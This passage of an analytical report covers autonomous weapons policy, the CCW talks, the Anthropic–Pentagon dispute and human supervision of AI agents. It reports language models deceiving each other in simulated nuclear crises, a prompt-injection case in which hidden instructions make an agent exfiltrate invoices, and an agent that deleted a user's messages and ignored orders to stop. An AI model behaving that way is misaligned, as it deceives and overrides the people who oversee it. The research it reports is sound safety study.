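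Some defenders of these weapons prefer to compare them with artillery. Antena 3 describes experts who think the law should one day require weapons to carry AI, because an unguided shell can't see what it is about to hit. This is a good argument against unguided shells but a weaker one for removing people, since a guided weapon with a human operator can also avoid civilians. The argument is strongest when jamming prevents an operator from controlling the weapon. Nobody has published error rates for autonomous drones and human pilots under the same conditions, which would be needed to support Arkin's claim.

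### Does existing law already cover this?

Some governments and lawyers argue that no new ban is necessary because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. For example, it is already a crime to use a weapon in a town if it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. States that have joined the main 1977 treaty on protecting civilians must also check, before adopting a new weapon, whether they could use it lawfully.

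Attacks in Zaporizhzhia give this argument some support. Local air-defence officials say Russia sent autonomous drones to attack propane tanks and fuel pumps as well as military recruitment offices. If Russian officers sent a drone to attack an ordinary petrol station, they made the worst decision themselves, and the attack would have been just as unlawful with a human pilot. A more accurate drone would only have carried out their decision more reliably. Help Net Security considers deliberate use against civilians the gravest danger of autonomous weapons, but accepts their use against military targets.

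The existing rules of war don't specify how much a commander must know about what a weapon will do, or how long it may search before a person has to check on it. Two armies could both claim to obey them while one confined its drones to a trench for five minutes and the other let them roam a district all day. A specific rule would make violations easier to identify, though it wouldn't stop a government willing to break the general ones.

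### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it may be unfair to blame anyone when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes. The commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it.

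One reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to launch. An officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack has taken a reckless risk, as if he had fired shells blindly into a town. OKO.press adds that removing the operator could shift responsibility to the commanders and politicians who approved the system, because they could no longer blame the operator.

Unforeseen failures are a bigger problem with autonomous weapons than with civilian agents, because prosecutors of war crimes usually have to prove intent or something close to it. Human mistakes can go unprosecuted for the same reason. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, on the grounds that they had not known the building was a hospital. Autonomous weapons could make deaths for which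 nobody is prosecuted more common. A state could still accept strict liability for the unlawful deaths its weapons cause and compensate the families.

### Should a machine decide a death?

Other opponents would object even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that something unable to understand what a life is worth should not decide to kill a person. On this view, a soldier at least has the chance to recognise the other person as human and show mercy, whereas software treats that person only as data that matches a pattern.

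One objection to the dignity argument is that war already kills people without any such recognition. A howitzer crew usually never sees whom it hits, and a landmine can't show mercy. If using autonomous weapons saved a thousand civilians, it would be hard to tell their families that those civilians should have died by human decision instead. Defenders can answer that many countries banned anti-personnel landmines partly because they kill without anyone's judgment, and that howitzer crews at least act on a person's choice of target.

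Better technology won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether some ways of killing are wrong regardless of how many people die. The argument applies strongly to drones that hunt people, less to drones that attack vehicles with people inside, and not at all to systems that shoot down missiles. It therefore supports banning autonomous weapons that target people more than it supports banning all autonomous weapons.

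### Escalation at machine speed

The last main argument is that machines could escalate a conflict into a war nobody intended, because they can respond faster than leaders can intervene. Suppose two countries' forces each answer an attack with 20% more force than they received. If each reply takes six hours, the violence roughly doubles in a day, and leaders have time to telephone each other. If each reply takes ten seconds, the violence doubles in about 40 seconds. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, called this a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018), by analogy with the Flash Crash. No authority could pause two armies the way the futures exchange paused trading during the crash.

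There is little direct evidence that the speed of autonomous systems leads to unintended escalation. It did in a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), but that was a single game with human players imagining future weapons.

Autonomy can also slow a crisis down. When Iran shot down an unmanned US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. If a crew had died, he would have been under more pressure to attack. Commanders can wait longer before acting when only machines are at risk. But they may also take more chances with machines, such as flying them closer to an enemy's border.

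The danger depends on what the machines may do without human permission. A system that only intercepts incoming missiles gives the other side little to retaliate against, but one that also attacks the launchers could violate another country's airspace in response to a false alarm.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested what language models do when they control countries in a simulated crisis. In each run, the same model played all eight fictional nations for 14 turns. On each turn, every nation chose among 27 kinds of action, from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, with ten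 runs of each of three scenarios.

All five models escalated to some degree, often by building up arms, and did so in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent, which suggests that training matters a great deal. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as the starting point for later work.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could be different. Chance sometimes made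 an action more severe than the model had chosen.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never made any of the eight kinds of concessions available, which went up to complete surrender. They also deceived each other by announcing restraint and then attacking. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no fixed end and lost all of them, but when it faced a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games.

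GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is perhaps the most useful result for anyone who might rely on such a model. A ministry that tested the model only in open-ended crises would have judged it restrained, and could have discovered its mistake in a real crisis with an ultimatum.

The 95% figure is much less informative and does not estimate how often an AI would start a nuclear war. Payne designed the crises to be severe and included nuclear weapons among the options, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Nobody died when they escalated, and they had no generals, allies or voters to answer to. Twenty-one games among three models are also too few to give reliable rates for particular situations.

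The study had no human players for comparison either. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 214 national security experts and several OpenAI models played through a fictional crisis between the US and China. People and models broadly agreed on many choices but differed on individual actions. The models' choices also depended on whether they decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. If such a small change in the set-up can alter a model's choices, a simulation can reveal ways the model might fail but can't show that it is safe.

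### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

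People often cite Petrov as proof that a human must stay in the loop. His case is good evidence that a person can notice when a machine's report makes no sense, as staff also did in the American false alarm of 1980. It is weaker evidence that he prevented a war, because his job was to report an attack, not to order a response, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation anyway. Petrov later said he had been only about 50% sure. Another officer might have followed procedure and passed the warning on.

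A machine could also have applied some of his reasoning. Engineers could write a fixed rule that no satellite warning counts as an attack until radar confirms it, and an AI system could learn that a strike with five missiles is implausible. But designers can't easily build in a general distrust of the warning system that would cover faults they never considered. Real nuclear attacks have been so rare that a model would have to learn about them almost entirely from simulations, which reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them.

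A ban on unsupervised agents would not have applied to the Soviet satellites, which were fixed automation that sent warnings to a person. Nor would it stop a government today from replacing Petrov with an AI system that assesses the warning and reports to a general. A human would remain in the loop, because the general would still decide whether to launch. But he might have ten minutes to act on a confident report, with no officer under him who had looked at the raw data and doubted the warning.

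## Which laws and treaties restrict autonomous weapons?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them as they do to other weapons, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. Some governments have written their own policies, which they can change. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to draft more specific rules but left open whether these would be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

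### The Red Cross proposal

The best-known proposal for a treaty came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale. Armies would have to use them away from civilians, under the supervision of someone able to switch them off in time.

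An anti-missile battery on a warship would mostly meet the proposal's requirements, because it attacks incoming missiles, which have nobody on board, its rules are fixed, and its crew can turn it off. Batteries that might fire at aircraft are a harder case. In March 2003, the computer of a US Patriot battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. A military jet is a lawful target, so the proposal wouldn't necessarily forbid an automatic battery from engaging one, but it would require tight limits wherever friendly or civilian planes might fly.

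A loitering drone circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, for example, looks for the signals of air-defence radars. A military radar is the right kind of target, but the drone may search for hours, and a mobile radar that was in an empty field at launch may be next to a school by the time the drone finds it. The ICRC's rule would therefore allow such a drone only on short flights over a small area free of civilians, with someone able to call it off.

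The rule would prohibit the same drone if it looked for soldiers, however accurate it was. The drones that Ukraine reportedly tested near Bakhmut would have broken both parts of the rule, because they searched for people to attack and nobody was supervising them.

The supervision requirement would probably limit armies more than any other. They want autonomous drones largely because these can keep working when jamming cuts the link to the operator, but nobody can supervise a drone without that link. Supporters of the rule can reply that a drone nobody can recall is also the most likely to hit something its commander didn't intend.

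A rule that distinguishes people from objects also protects people less than it seems to. A drone that attacks an army truck will usually kill the driver, and the rule would still permit the attack. This fits the argument that software shouldn't single out a human being to kill, but it won't satisfy anyone concerned mainly with the number of deaths. Much also depends on how predictable a weapon must be. A drone that kept learning after launch would clearly fail, but governments would have to decide how many mistakes make an ordinary image-recognition system too unpredictable.

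### Thirteen years of expert talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which countries add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995, governments agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them. Campaigners often cite this protocol as a precedent, although armies had much less to lose by giving up blinding lasers than they would by giving up autonomous drones.

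Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. In 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. It made little further progress until 2023, when the member countries asked it to work out the elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The members also met every year to review the work, but their 2025 meeting lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

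The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Opposition from the US and Russia had left that outcome in doubt until the last day (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defined autonomous weapons in much the usual way. The final version excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment to strike, such as a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates.

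*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article from 日本時事新聞 based on the conference documents, gives the most detailed account of the final version. Countries would operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and people would remain responsible for what the weapons did. Countries would also limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They would guard against biased data and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

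Much of the final text resembles the restrictions in the ICRC's proposal, but the prohibitions are missing. The ICRC complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of existing law. The text omits a ban on unpredictable weapons, even though the ban had broad support. The phrase "where feasible" also creates a large exception, since an army could argue that it isn't feasible to stop a drone whose radio link has been jammed.

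### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and had to decide what the experts should do next. Governments arrived with very different plans.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven countries | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
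| Proposal in a conference paper | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference adopted | An "instrument" of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements while writing a treaty instead of holding another round of discussion beforehand. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wanted a treaty negotiated within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

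The US replied that governments could apply non-binding guidelines without waiting for ratification and update them as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The American plan gave the experts until the end of 2029 to write the first version of the guidelines, which weakens the otherwise reasonable argument about speed.

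Before the conference, its chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating without first deciding whether the result would be legally binding, according to a Human Rights Watch official quoted in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The final decision was closest to the three countries' proposal but did not include the word "negotiate".

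The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. On the opening day, Russia refused to accept the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which relays the news agency DPA. No other country supported the demand. The observers include the European Union, and a senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the EU from speaking. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so it couldn't formally review how countries were applying the existing treaty.

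Delegates reached a deal early on Saturday 21 November. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument.

### Who blocked a binding mandate?

The final document doesn't name the countries that objected, and press accounts differ. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Russia blocked formal negotiations, and Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also blames Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss report that singles out the US among the opponents. In *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, activists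 blame both Russia and the US but consider Russia the main obstructor that week.

Separating the dispute over procedure from the one over a treaty makes these accounts easier to reconcile. Only Russia held up the agenda. The clearest evidence on the treaty concerns the US, which wrote on 4 November that it preferred a non-binding document. Russia hadn't publicly stated its position beforehand, but it had resisted binding rules for years, and Israel also opposed them. Greater Russian cooperation therefore seems unlikely to have secured a binding mandate by itself.

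The CCW's consensus rule let governments such as the US and Russia block a treaty that would have bound them only if they joined it. Joining a CCW protocol is optional, and by May 2026, 111 of the 128 CCW parties had joined the one on blinding lasers. The US and Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. They may still have had reason to object, because a treaty that most countries accept could put pressure on their allies to refuse to buy or host their autonomous weapons.

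### What the two-year mandate allows

The decision goes a little further than the one from 2023 because the experts will write the instrument rather than just a list of elements. They will consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help countries follow it, and whether the law needs to develop further. In their 2028 report, they must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether countries should adopt it as a binding protocol.

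The experts will have 20 days of meetings over two years, starting on 1 March 2027. The seven countries wanted more days than that for 2027 alone. The experts have to agree by consensus, so the governments that rejected binding negotiations in November can block a binding recommendation in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding agreement was still possible. Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. A News reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding treaty. Both reactions are fair, because the countries agreed for the first time to write something, but no government gave up its right to stop the result from becoming law.

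### Votes at the UN General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so Russia and the US can't block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
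| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |

The vote totals have barely moved, but the US, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, has changed sides. The resolutions have also become more demanding. The first asked the Secretary-General for a report, while the one of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW's members to proceed to negotiating an instrument. Many countries still voted for it, which is better news for treaty supporters than the flat totals suggest.

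However, the 163 votes for negotiating an instrument were not necessarily votes for a binding treaty. Halfway through the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign's worldwide count is 130 in favour and about a dozen opposed, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The campaign wants a treaty, but its counts are probably a better guide to support for one than the UN vote.

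General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Countries with autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty restricting them. 日本時事新聞 points out that if North Korea, Russia, China and the US all stayed out, Japan would take on obligations while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. (China abstained in October.) Supporters can point to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The US, Russia and China refused to join that treaty too, but more than 160 countries did join, and most of them destroyed their stocks.

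### The Pentagon's own rule

US policy on autonomous weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a human must approve every attack, though many people read it that way. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva experts, the US explained that the appropriate level varies with the situation. People have to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control it manually.

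An officer might study the intelligence on an enemy air-defence site, then send three radar-hunting drones to search ten square kilometres for an hour. The officer's judgment about the place, the time and the type of target could be enough to satisfy the directive, even if nobody watches the drones or can call them back.

The directive is stricter about how the Pentagon develops these weapons. Engineers must test them under realistic conditions. They must design each weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or get further instructions from an operator before continuing. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. Some weapons don't need this review, including those that attack only targets a person has selected and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against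 sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It kept the phrase about human judgment, added the department's ethical principles for AI, and extended the exemption for defensive systems to those that protect uncrewed vehicles. OpenAI cited the 2023 version when it published terms from its Pentagon contract in early 2026. Because the directive is only a policy, a defense secretary can change it without Congress's approval, though Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days.

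### Bills to put limits into law

A statute would be harder to undo. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, proposed in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from killing with an autonomous weapon unless a human authorised it. It would also ban using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Two other Senate proposals from 2026, Adam Schiff's HALO Act and Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, would also regulate military AI.

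The hardest part of drafting such a law is deciding what a human has to authorise. If sending the three drones counts as authorising whatever they attack, the law would add little to the directive. If a person has to approve each target, the law would rule out the drones but also affect some defensive weapons. A ship's automatic guns could still shoot down missiles, because that kills nobody, but they would need permission to fire at a fast boat with a crew. Lawmakers could exempt the defence of ships and bases, as the directive does in its review process. An exemption for "defence" would need clear limits, though, because armies describe many attacks as defensive.

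The power to waive the rule matters just as much, because a defense secretary who could suspend it for any urgent need would probably do so in a major war, when autonomous weapons would be most tempting. Congress could reduce that risk by making waivers expire quickly or by refusing to fund weapons that break the rule. Lawmakers often attach military proposals to the annual defense authorization act because separate bills seldom pass.

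### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to restrict the US military through its contract terms, refusing to let it use the model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, and Claude was available on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but considered current models too unreliable for them.

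The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. The combination was odd because the first threat treated Claude as dangerous and the second treated it as indispensable.

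After Anthropic refused to concede, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them up to six months to switch. The Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk in early March. Officials had mostly used such powers with foreign suppliers in mind. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

The courts initially reached different results. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the government's control over military procurement during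 a conflict. Neither decision was final, and neither established that a company can dictate how the military uses its product.

The dispute also showed how easily a customer can get around one supplier's terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's deadline. Its published terms bar the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Pentagon policy requires human judgment rather than control, so this clause may exclude very little. OpenAI put more weight on running its models only in the cloud, since an autonomous drone generally needs a model on board. This limit would prevent the models from guiding a drone whose communications are jammed, but a headquarters could still use them to choose the targets it sends to a drone.

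### Nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The US, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, which also covered actions critical to informing that decision. The statement with China doesn't cover those actions, so an AI system could still assess warnings of an attack, as it could under a ban on unsupervised agents. The statement is not a treaty and includes no way to check what either country does.

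In the defence authorization act for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. This statement of policy carries no penalty. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have denied funds to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

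## Does a human supervisor make an agent safer?

A ban on unsupervised agents would help only if supervised agents cause less harm. Mitchell and colleagues think that agents under some human control offer a better balance of risks and benefits, but that this depends on how people are involved. Experiments suggest that supervisors stop some of an agent's mistakes but approve many others, and that how many they stop depends heavily on their working conditions.

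### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time, information, competence, authority and a reason to say no. Lack of time is the best-known problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers who use AI assistants described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry.

An accurate request for approval can still leave out information the supervisor needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. Several steps later, it asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who hasn't followed the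 earlier steps.

People lose skills when they mostly watch. In a 2003 briefing on its Patriot air-defence batteries, the US Army admitted that officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft after 12 years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

A supervisor has authority only if the agent can't ignore her. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and didn't stop when she told it to. Agents may also try another way to do what a supervisor has refused, so separate software has to enforce her decision.

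A human supervisor may have little incentive to reject an agent's recommendations. A junior trader who rejects a profitable order may have to explain the missed profit to her manager, and if rejecting an order prevents an accident, nobody may ever know. Few people will blame her for approving what the system recommended.

### Automation bias in cockpits and hospitals

Even a well-placed human supervisor can succumb to automation bias, either by following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence or by missing problems it hasn't reported. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with students in a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students noticed only 59% of such events, compared with 97% for students working without it. When it recommended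 a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

Professionals make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

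| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong in most cases where the suggestion was misleading. The experiment doesn't show how often doctors are misled in hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a hospital would tolerate. A more reliable system would mislead doctors less often, but they might also check it less.

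A supervisor can also recognise the right answer and still follow the AI's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors changed the patient's treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly.

Some evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared information for specialists. Their notes did not differ detectably from those of colleagues without the chatbot, which suggests that the specialists weren't simply copying it. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

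There is less evidence on military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew least were more wary. The participants were members of the public, so investigations of real Patriot crews are better evidence of how soldiers act under pressure.

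### People approving agents' actions

Yan's experiment comes closest to the human supervision that many proposals would require. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the excessive ones. About a third of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

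For another group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to a person. People still approved 46% of the excessive actions. A further group wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files, but mostly chose to decide case by case. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. They saw fewer requests than people who reviewed every action, but they blocked less.

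The stakes were low, and some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight. Yan also later recruited some members of the group with rules, without randomly assigning them. A grid engineer would know more and be more careful, but would also face harder questions.

Better information can help supervisors catch unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make a total of 960 decisions about an agent's proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary approval request, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe proposals and typically took 16 seconds. When the display linked the request to the relevant earlier steps, they approved 24% and took 33 seconds. They also approved fewer of the legitimate proposals, 86% compared with 92%.

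Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. A plain log of the agent's steps reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further gain from organising the facts could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, so other researchers need to repeat the study. They also tested a program that traced where each file's contents came from and blocked suspicious or unclear actions. With one agent, it cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3% to 5.0%. They used different tests for the program and the volunteers, but the result suggests software can stop some violations before a tired person has to find them.

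Software developers, who have the most experience with agents, also struggle to supervise them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes that caused no visible failure. They often missed these mistakes but felt highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a step-by-step account of an agent's work.

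Many users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Combining two kinds of supervision isn't necessarily safer. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when needed read its approval requests less closely.

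Even the weakest supervision in the two approval experiments stopped a substantial share of bad actions. So a supervisor probably makes an agent safer if the agent would have the same powers without one. But a company that counts on the supervisor may give the agent more powers, which could cancel out the benefit.

### Six seconds for each action

Suppose one supervisor has to approve everything an agent proposes, and it proposes 600 actions an hour. If she takes no breaks, she has six seconds for each action. If a proper check takes 33 seconds, as it typically did with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested, she can check about 109 actions an hour, or 18% of the total. Checking all 600 would take about five and a half hours, so the company would need six supervisors to keep up.

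If 1% of the agent's 600 actions an hour are harmful, a supervisor who checks 109 of them at random will see about one of the six harmful ones. Six supervisors who performed as well as the volunteers would stop four or five of the harmful actions, but they would also refuse about 84 harmless ones an hour. On a power grid, some of those refusals could themselves cause damage. Real supervisors might also do worse than the volunteers, who had good reason to be suspicious because half the proposals they saw were unsafe.

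If an agent made 600 decisions an hour, a supervisor who spent three minutes on each could review only 20 of them. Fixed limits would have to handle the other 580.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, helped investigate what went wrong.

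The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. A Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi missiles when the jet began descending towards its own base. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them, because the computer's criteria for such missiles were so broad that the descending jet met them. The crew requested a friendly identification signal but got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the jet's transponder without the airmen knowing.

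The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they believed a missile was about to hit them and had about one minute to decide, so they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them because their communications equipment was still on its way from the US.

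Commanders then tried to add another human check by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The officer either didn't know or didn't remember what his order would do.

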